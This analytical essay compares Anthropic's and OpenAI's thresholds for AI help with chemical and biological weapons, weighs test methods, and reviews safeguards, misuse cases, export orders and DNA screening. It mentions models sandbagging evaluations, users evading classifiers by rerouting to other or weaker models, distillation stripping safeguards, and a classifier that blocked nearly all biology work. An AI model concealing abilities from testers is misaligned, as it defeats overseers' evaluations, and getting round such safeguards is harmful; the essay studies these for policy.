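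Chemical and nuclear weapons get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI uses biological evaluations to judge the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers the biological danger potentially more severe. A model that is unusually capable in chemistry could therefore go unnoticed. OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model became able to help with these weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

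The best guide to what a halt involves comes from cybersecurity, where the framework has the same rule. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended much Astra-related research until it could meet a tougher security standard. These steps also came after another OpenAI model breached the systems of the company Hugging Face.

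On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached Critical and announced stronger safeguards for its release. So the company paused selected work and then went ahead. It might be stricter about biology, where a mistake could be harder to reverse, but the rule for biology has the same wording.

These definitions may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document.

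### The four thresholds compared

| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a known weapon with catastrophic potential, and using it | No baseline in the definition | Classifiers, access controls, monitoring and security against theft |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more uses; advice to policymakers |
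| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or producing a regulated or novel biological one without human involvement | No baseline in the definition | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

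### One invented model under both policies

A hypothetical model, X, helps a funded team of trained biologists as much as a leading specialist would. It helps a student no more than a web search would, perhaps because it is only useful to people who know what to ask.

X does not reach either company's lower threshold, because CB-1 and High concern people with basic training. It crosses the upper threshold CB-2 because it replaces the specialist, provided that the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. It crosses the other upper threshold, Critical, because it enables experts to develop a dangerous new threat. A model can therefore reach the upper level at either company without reaching the lower one.

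The companies would agree about X's abilities but treat it very differently. OpenAI's rule would require the company to halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic could continue to train and sell X with classifiers that covered more kinds of biological work. But the dangerous customer here is a well-equipped team of biologists, which could look very much like the trusted users who get exemptions from those classifiers.

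If X is slightly different, the companies may also disagree about whether it has crossed a line. Suppose the team could have designed the weapon without X, and X only halves the time it takes. X would no longer replace anyone, so it would be below CB-2. It would probably be below Critical too, since it is odd to say that a model enables people to do what they could already do. The version of CB-2 that Anthropic dropped in May might have covered X, if the weapon was dangerous enough. Under the current definitions, a model could bring an attack forward by years without crossing any of the four thresholds.

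Now suppose X helps the team create a new organism but not spread it, and the team can't work out how to spread it on its own. X probably crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers developing a threat but not delivering it, but probably doesn't cross Anthropic's CB-2, which includes deployment.

The scale of the harm matters too. If the weapon could kill 50,000 people, X is below CB-2. That death toll is well above OpenAI's general definition of severe harm, but OpenAI also says the danger at its Critical level could cause millions of deaths, so it could defend rating X as Critical or not.

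Finally, suppose that X can run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated biological threat without human help. X would then meet the Critical threshold. Anthropic has no equivalent clause, and CB-2 doesn't apply because the threat isn't new. Anthropic would have to ask whether someone with basic training could direct the system. If so, X would cross CB-1, and Anthropic could keep developing it under its existing safeguards.

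These verdicts also depend on who takes part in the tests. If a company tried the original X only on students, it would find nothing to worry about and have no reason to apply the upper threshold.

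## Can a test show that a model has crossed the line?

The decisive test would be to give a model to a capable team and see whether the team makes a novel weapon. That would break the laws against such weapons, and it would be wrong even if it were legal, because success would produce a weapon and a record of how to make it. Every judgement about whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends on substitutes, such as written questions, expert opinion, plans that are never carried out and harmless laboratory work.

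Engineers often use substitutes too, but they can usually check them against the real thing. A crash-test dummy is useful because researchers have compared dummies with people injured in accidents. Nobody can make a similar comparison for tests of whether a model could help design a new weapon of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

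### Knowledge benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a developer can easily run on every version of a model. A low score is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, provided it was trying to answer. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could give real help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that the questions may resemble text in the training data, that developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark, and that skill with written problems may not carry over to a laboratory. Developers also use benchmarks to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but a lower score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that its tests cover knowledge and experimental design, but not every ability that could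 matter in practice.

Testing a model on unpublished questions ensures that it didn't see the answers in training. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used unpublished biological data. In one task, the model had to find patterns in experimental results and design new sequences. It performed about as well as the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for such work. Anthropic calls this kind of result "necessary but insufficient". A model probably has to do well on such tasks to be of much use in designing anything new, but it could do well and still lack most of what a weapon requires.

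As models improve, benchmarks become less useful for showing that a model hasn't crossed the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts average 0.22, so a developer can no longer cite that test as reassurance. Anthropic also plans to retire another automated test because its grading can reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones.

### Expert red-teaming

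In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, as an attacker would, and judge what they receive. One success can show that the model has an ability, but failure is harder to interpret because other experts might have asked better questions.

Anthropic had its experts rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of the three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The testers also reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, played down practical obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. Anthropic relied heavily on these weaknesses when it concluded that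 the model had not crossed CB-2.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts. The chemists' scores suggest that the objection is right, because replacing one chemist could have changed the result considerably. A 4 is also hard to award, because the reviewer has to recognise an insight that only a few people in the world could supply, and even a good specialist may not be able to.

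### Uplift trials and harmless stand-ins

Companies mostly define their thresholds by how much difference a model makes, and an uplift trial is the only one of these methods that measures this. If people with the model do much better than people without it, the trial can establish uplift for those people on that task. A small difference rules out only effects large enough for the trial to detect, and the largest laboratory trial of beginners would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

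In one harmless stand-in task for the Mythos 5.1 system card, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

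This is very close to the question behind CB-2. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise, but still judged the model below the threshold because of the weaknesses its red-teamers had found. That judgement may well be correct, since the exercise involved only a few teams making defensive plans on paper, and every team had the model, so there was no comparison group. But it depended on how Anthropic weighed two kinds of test that supported different conclusions, and its policy does not set those weights in advance.

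### Turning a threshold into an experiment

A more formal approach is to write down what would count as crossing the line before collecting any data. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, did this for an unreleased model. The researchers came from Amazon and from Nemesys Insights, an outside firm. They tested whether the model helped people with little training to plan attacks, in six steps:

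1. They defined who could take part. For most weapons, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a relevant degree. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527.
2. They fixed the threat. Each participant received a fictional attacker's profile and budget, along with a scenario that specified the weapon and the target. Most scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, while the nuclear one was about obtaining material.
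3. They divided participants into three groups. One group planned with only the internet and another with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This separated help in creating a plan from help in improving one.
4. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Some were scientists, and others were experts on terrorism or security. Each plan received four to six assessments.
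5. They applied a rule for "material uplift". The model had to produce a statistically significant gain on at least one measure, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The gain also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. It had to appear both in new plans and in revised ones.
6. They ran supporting checks on whether the model's instructions were expert-level and practical, and whether the plans were likely enough to succeed. An overall finding of uplift required the model to exceed every criterion.

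The model produced material uplift only for radiological weapons, and biology showed the least cause for concern. But in all four areas, the specialists rated enough of the model's instructions as expert-level to pass the supporting check. A tester who looked only at the answers could therefore have flagged all four areas, although the comparison between groups supported flagging only radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards and reports that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

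The strict rule makes false alarms less likely but makes a real effect easier to miss. Both the 5% significance level and the 10% minimum are choices, and Gupta and colleagues expect such details to need recalibration as models improve. The grades are predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about novel weapons. The participants never had to design one, since the scenario told them what to use. The researchers excluded trained people, reasoning that they could already plan an attack without AI. That makes sense for a threshold like CB-1, but CB-2 is about a trained team that needs the model's help. The check on likely success compares the plans with past plots, hardly any of which involved novel weapons. Researchers could repeat the study with experts and a harmless design problem, but they would have to grade ideas whose real performance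 nobody knows.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

Even a good test makes mistakes. Suppose that 10% of models have the dangerous ability, and that a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 models.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the ability | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lacks the ability | 90 | 810 | 900 |
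| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged model has the ability is 80 in 170, or about 47%. For a cleared model, it is 20 in 830, or about 2.4%. Over half of the flags are false alarms because harmless models are much more common.

The meaning of a test result depends on how common the ability is among models, as well as on the test's accuracy. If half of all models had the ability, a flagged model would have an 89% chance of having it and a cleared model an 18% chance. A clean result therefore becomes less reassuring as more models gain the ability, even if the test doesn't change.

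A second test helps if its errors differ from the first test's. If two fully independent tests flag a model, the original numbers give a probability of about 88% that it has the ability. But two written tests may fail in the same way, so the second would add little.

Nobody knows the tests' real error rates. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need models they already knew could help design new weapons of mass destruction, and they have none.

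### Models that perform below their ability

A model can also do worse in a test than it would for a determined user. It may refuse, so developers often test versions without safeguards. Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed, though the company does not think this changed its conclusions significantly. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses its red-teamers found were more pronounced in this version than in the final model, and this suspicion slightly lowered its confidence in the verdict.

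Testers may also give a model too few resources. The LessWrong review estimates that the people who attempted the sequence-design task had resources worth two to ten times as much as the model's.

It would be harder to notice if a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that advanced models might conceal dangerous abilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. A model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one, so concealment mainly produces false reassurance. In the example, if concealment cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 80% to 40%, the probability that a cleared model has the ability would rise from 2.4% to 6.9%.

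### How much evidence should a restriction need?

One simple rule is to restrict a model when the probability that it has the ability, multiplied by the expected loss if it does, exceeds the harm done by the restriction. That harm includes preventing useful research. For now, this assumes that the restriction would prevent the whole loss.

Suppose the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is $10 billion and the restriction costs $1 billion. For the flagged model, 47% of $10 billion is $4.7 billion, so the rule favours restriction. For the cleared model, the figure is $0.24 billion, so the rule favours release. Now suppose the expected loss is $100 billion, which could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The figure for the cleared model rises to $2.4 billion, so the rule favours restricting it too, and the test no longer affects the decision.

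Critics can fairly object that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction, because somebody can always imagine a worse disaster. According to a published summary, the essay *anthropic please dont ruin bio* (2026) makes the related argument that all technology can be used for good or harm, and that Anthropic has not shown that the balance is unusually bad for AI in biology.

The reply is that a frightening loss does not justify a restriction by itself. Anyone proposing one must also defend the probabilities and show how much of the harm it would prevent. If attackers could easily switch to another model and the restriction prevented only 1% of the loss, its benefit in the last example would fall from $2.4 billion to $24 million, far below its $1 billion cost. The cost could also be much higher if the restriction delayed an important medicine. A narrow safeguard may therefore pass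 a cost-benefit test even when a ban does not.

This reply answers the objection that the rule would permit anything, but it does not specify which probabilities to use. Two reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred and lead them to opposite decisions. If developers published the probability and severity of harm they would accept, the two could at least see where they disagreed. Stelling and colleagues looked for such statements in the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on this point.

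### The "cannot rule out" standard

Companies have sometimes applied strict safeguards without first determining whether a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model needed them but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* added that the company might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

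Under this standard, the developer has to show that there is no danger, whereas normally the person who wants a restriction has to show that there is one. Uncertainty therefore counts in favour of safeguards. That is reasonable when the safeguards impose little burden and can be reversed, while the harm would be severe and irreversible. But no test can meet the standard if it is taken literally, since even the cleared model in the example has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Somebody still has to decide what probability of danger is acceptable.

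The precaution can also last a long time. More than a year later, Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, and treats the model as though it does.

Anthropic states definitively that its models have not crossed the CB-2 line. But its June *Claude Fable 5* system card called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and the company restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway. Having some of the stricter safeguards already in place makes a mistaken verdict less dangerous. The same approach would be much harder to apply to OpenAI's Critical threshold, where a positive verdict requires a halt to development. A company that halted whenever it could not rule out the danger might have to stop for a very long time.

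### Who should judge?

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training. But they also profit from releasing the models, choose the tests, and can reword the threshold, as Anthropic did in May.

Outside evaluators can catch weak arguments if they get enough access. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The LessWrong review found no sign of a comparable outside check on the weapons verdict for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers. Evaluators paid by the developer also have a reason to please it, and the developer may control what they can see and publish.

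Government bodies have the advantage of being able to work with secret information, which is particularly important for weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has agreements with five large developers, which often provide versions with weaker safeguards, and it can test models in classified settings. Experts from across the government can take part, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models from inside government. The US national laboratories that design nuclear weapons can check a model's answers against research that no AI company is allowed to see.

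The public learns little from such tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the US government finalised a voluntary testing framework by August but has not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part.

Governments may not be fully independent either. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to do research, but if it also began judging models, it would be judging those made by two of its main funders.

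Government specialists are probably best placed to recognise a dangerous new design, and an outside reviewer with access to the evidence can check whether a developer's reasoning supports its conclusion. But under a voluntary system neither can stop a release, so the developer still makes the final decision about its own product.

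## What can be restricted, and how much does it achieve?

A company or government can restrict a model judged dangerous in several ways, from blocking some of its answers to withdrawing it from everyone. A measure that works against a beginner copying a known weapon may do little against a team of biologists designing a new one, and most measures also hinder honest scientists.

### Refusals and classifiers

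Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users can often get past a refusal, so some developers add classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's responses. If a classifier flags a question to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to a weaker fallback model.

Deciding what the classifiers should block is hard because medical research can also involve viruses and toxins. Making a live vaccine means growing the virus it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. AI researchers objected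 as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. This mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

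That is a major drawback, and the restrictions mainly protect against beginners. A beginner has to ask basic questions about a known weapon, which are fairly easy to recognise, whereas an expert may need help with only one step, and the request can look like ordinary research. Even against beginners, the safeguards of 2025 were weak, as the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues showed.

### Vetted access for biologists

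A company can vet users instead of judging each question. It checks who biologists are and what they intend to do, then gives those it approves a version of the model with fewer blocks. OpenAI asks organisations for this information on its page *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and handles access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biology, separately.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. In August, the company published protein designs it had made with its Mythos and Opus models, but Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company was still blocking life-science research in its most capable model. By September it had set up an access programme with the US government but had not opened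 enrolment, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Most outside biologists therefore spent at least the summer without abilities that Anthropic's own staff were using. Researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Vetting should stop a stranger with no credible reason to do dangerous work, but it is much weaker against an insider. The FBI concluded that the person who killed five people with contaminated letters in 2001 was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, and he would have passed almost any check of his credentials. Vetting also favours established institutions. A new company may wait longer for access than a large university, and a scientist in a country the developer doesn't serve may get no access at all.

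### Account monitoring

Monitoring can reveal a purpose that no single question would. A company looks for patterns across an account's history, investigates the suspicious ones, bans users and warns the authorities.

To investigate misuse after the fact, a company has to keep records, which customers with unpublished research or medical data dislike. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and admitted that this hurt its relations with customers. For Fable 5.1, it is building a system that will keep the records in storage the customer controls, and until that is ready, it lets eligible customers use the model with no retention. So for some customers, Anthropic has given up part of its ability to investigate after the fact, for commercial reasons.

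Monitoring usually takes effect after the model has given some help. It is also the only measure here that provides information about what would-be attackers are doing.

### The five cases Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. To the company's knowledge, this is the first such disclosure by a private company. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions and does not claim that they meant harm.

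One investigation began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The researchers were apparently civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

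Around the same time, Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported region who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study planning.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. Another researcher, who aimed to develop painkillers and other drugs, used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and write software to generate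 new ones. In the fifth case, a researcher working on the redesign of toxins for a national research programme told Claude to keep some descriptions in progress reports vague.

In the two cases about venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had built it to keep beginners away from known weapons, and the users were experts designing new molecules. Measures that work for the lower threshold, CB-1, can therefore miss much of what the upper one, CB-2, covers. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably tell what an expert intends, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

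Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's account, which also promotes the company's product and casts doubt on competitors with looser safeguards. But the company published several failures of its own controls, which makes the account more believable. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed it before publication, thought it gave real-world support to existing fears, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Another expert, Klein, found the military connection concerning but told the newspaper that nobody knows whether the research was meant for weapons.

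Anthropic does not regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

The cases also complicate the argument for vetting. Checking credentials would not have been enough, because several of these researchers appear to have had real institutions and plausible projects behind them. Somebody would also have had to decide which institutions and governments to trust, which an AI company is poorly placed to do alone.

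### Limits on dangerous training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This means filtering text for general-purpose models, while for biological design tools the main worry is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from experts at several universities that training on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create.

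The best evidence on filtering training text comes from fairly small models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and performed as well on unrelated tasks. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of relevant material did not easily restore the missing knowledge. This matters for open-weight models because users can alter them freely and remove most other safeguards.

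The same experiments also showed filtering's main weakness, which is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful against beginners, who don't know what to supply. A capable team can bring its own papers and data, and a filter can't remove the hardest part of designing a novel weapon, because it isn't written down anywhere.

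Filtering has worked less well in design tools. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Outside researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further.

Most users would never notice a narrow filter on training data, but vaccine researchers and people who track emerging viruses may need exactly the data it removes. A company can switch off a classifier for a trusted scientist. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder, because the company would have to train and guard a separate version of the model.

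### Security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without classifiers or monitoring, and the developer cannot take it back. Companies defend against theft by limiting which employees can reach the weights, watching for unusual data transfers, and isolating the computers that hold the weights. RAND's scale for securing weights has five levels. The lower ones are meant to stop amateurs and criminals, and the top two the intelligence services of capable states.

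States matter here because several probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to the US intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites. Better security places almost no burden on outside biologists, but it costs the developer money and slows its engineers' work.

However, a rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic claims that seven laboratories in China have done this covertly to Claude since February 2026, and that the largest campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In Anthropic's research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little biology, and it did not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but it is hard to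 dispute that a company selling access to everyone lets rivals copy some of its model's abilities, even if it guards the weights.

### Withholding a release

A company can avoid distillation by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model's abilities had increased so much. It instead offered the model to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to the system card. Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and it has seen no distillation attempts against either.

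Withholding a model stops nearly all outsiders from using it, including the experts whom classifiers miss, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or someone who steals the model. It also hinders research more than any other step a company can take alone, because biologists with no link to a chosen partner cannot use the model, and neither can people working in fields that pose no danger.

The company also loses revenue, while its competitors can still release something similar, so long delays are unlikely unless others agree to them or a government gets involved. OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he disliked the government "picking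 the customers".

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days earlier. The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

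American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available to everybody.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security but gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. Nothing in its account suggests that biological or chemical weapons were involved.

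Anthropic pointed out that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a general way past them. But it admitted that perfect protection is probably impossible for any developer at present. If one narrow gap were enough to recall a model, it argued, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. Anthropic benefits from this argument, but the conclusion does follow if every model has such gaps. Outsiders cannot judge whether the government knew of something worse.

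The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Anthropic announced that the government would let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. On June 30, after reviewing the security concerns, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The suspension had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

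The episode showed that the government can withdraw a commercial model within hours, without a new law. If the danger had been a novel weapon, that speed could have been valuable, and losing 18 days to a false alarm would have done little harm by comparison.

But the power suited the purpose poorly, because officials applied a rule about nationality to a problem that had nothing to do with nationality. Anthropic could not tell from the letter what was wrong, so it did not know what evidence would end the suspension. Other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. Customers had to look for every internal tool that might pass data to one of the two models, including tools that picked up new models automatically.

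Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. Congress is considering new powers to halt a model that would not have to depend on nationality.

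Even a well-designed order would work only on a model that a company runs on its own computers. Once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall every copy.

### Do open-weight and foreign models make restrictions pointless?

Restricting the best American models may mostly inconvenience legitimate customers if attackers can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American safety rules do not apply.

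Biological design tools are even harder to control, because many of those with high potential for misuse are already fully open source. Developers also often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, according to experts cited by Bettelheim and Owens. A new law could cover future tools but could not withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The first of Anthropic's five cases gives the objection some practical support, because the platform could turn to a competitor when Claude refused. A classifier at one company may therefore change which model answers a question without preventing the answer.

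In the same case, however, the operator and the scientists kept returning to Claude after Anthropic banned their accounts, which suggests that the alternatives were worse for some of what they wanted. Somebody who has to hide behind a reseller or use a weaker model gets less help than an ordinary customer.

The lag in help with novel weapons may also differ from the four-month lag in general ability. It could be longer in biology if developers of open-weight models filter their training data or invest less in science. It could be shorter if a general-purpose model only needs to be good enough to run an open design tool. Nobody has published a measurement of the lag for work by experts. Distillation may shorten it further for models on general sale, which is a reason to think withholding a model gains more time than putting classifiers on it.

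The objection is strong against the claim that restricting a few companies will permanently prevent an ability from emerging, but weaker against the claim that restrictions can delay it and reduce the number of people who have it. Whether this justifies the harm to research depends on what happens during the delay.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that once a dangerous ability becomes widely available, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year until a good defence is ready. The defence will be ready three years from now, and the risk after that is small enough to ignore.

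| | Ability spreads after | Defence ready after | Time exposed | Approximate risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 0 months | 36 months | 36 months | 3.0% |
| Delay only | 4 months | 36 months | 32 months | 2.7% |
| Delay and faster work on the defence | 4 months | 24 months | 20 months | 1.7% |

The delay alone removes a ninth of the risk. Faster work on the defence removes much more, and would help even without a restriction. If nobody builds the defence, the delay only postpones the dangerous period by four months.

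Four months is a short time in medicine. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took nearly eleven months to go from a published genome to authorisation. A four-month delay is more useful for finishing a defence already under way, or for letting defenders use a new model before everyone else.

Some companies are trying the second approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted partners advanced biology models for work on preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab could support similar research. A restriction would be easier to justify if the people imposing it also said which defence they expected to finish and by when.

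### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening applies equally to designs from any AI model, including foreign and open-weight ones. Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it synthetically. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

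The invented team from the first section had an 80% chance of success at the design stage with its model's help, and a 50% chance at each of the three later stages. Suppose that restricting the model halves the chance at the design stage and that screening halves the chance at the production stage.

| | Design | Production | All four stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 80% | 50% | 10% |
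| Restricted model | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| DNA screening | 80% | 25% | 5% |
| Both | 40% | 25% | 2.5% |

In this example, the two measures are equally effective, and using both reduces the risk more than using either one alone. If the team finds an unrestricted model of the same quality, the first measure no longer reduces the risk, but the second still halves it.

Screening is also easier on honest biologists than the classifiers on Fable 5, which closed off whole fields. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, acknowledges that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. But most scientists still get what they ordered.

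Gammack complains that American suppliers have screened voluntarily, so a company that skips the checks can win the business. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for a legal duty to screen. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center finds that the safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and that screening rules do not bind the whole private market.

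The US government closed part of the gap on November 5, 2026. Under its new policy, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

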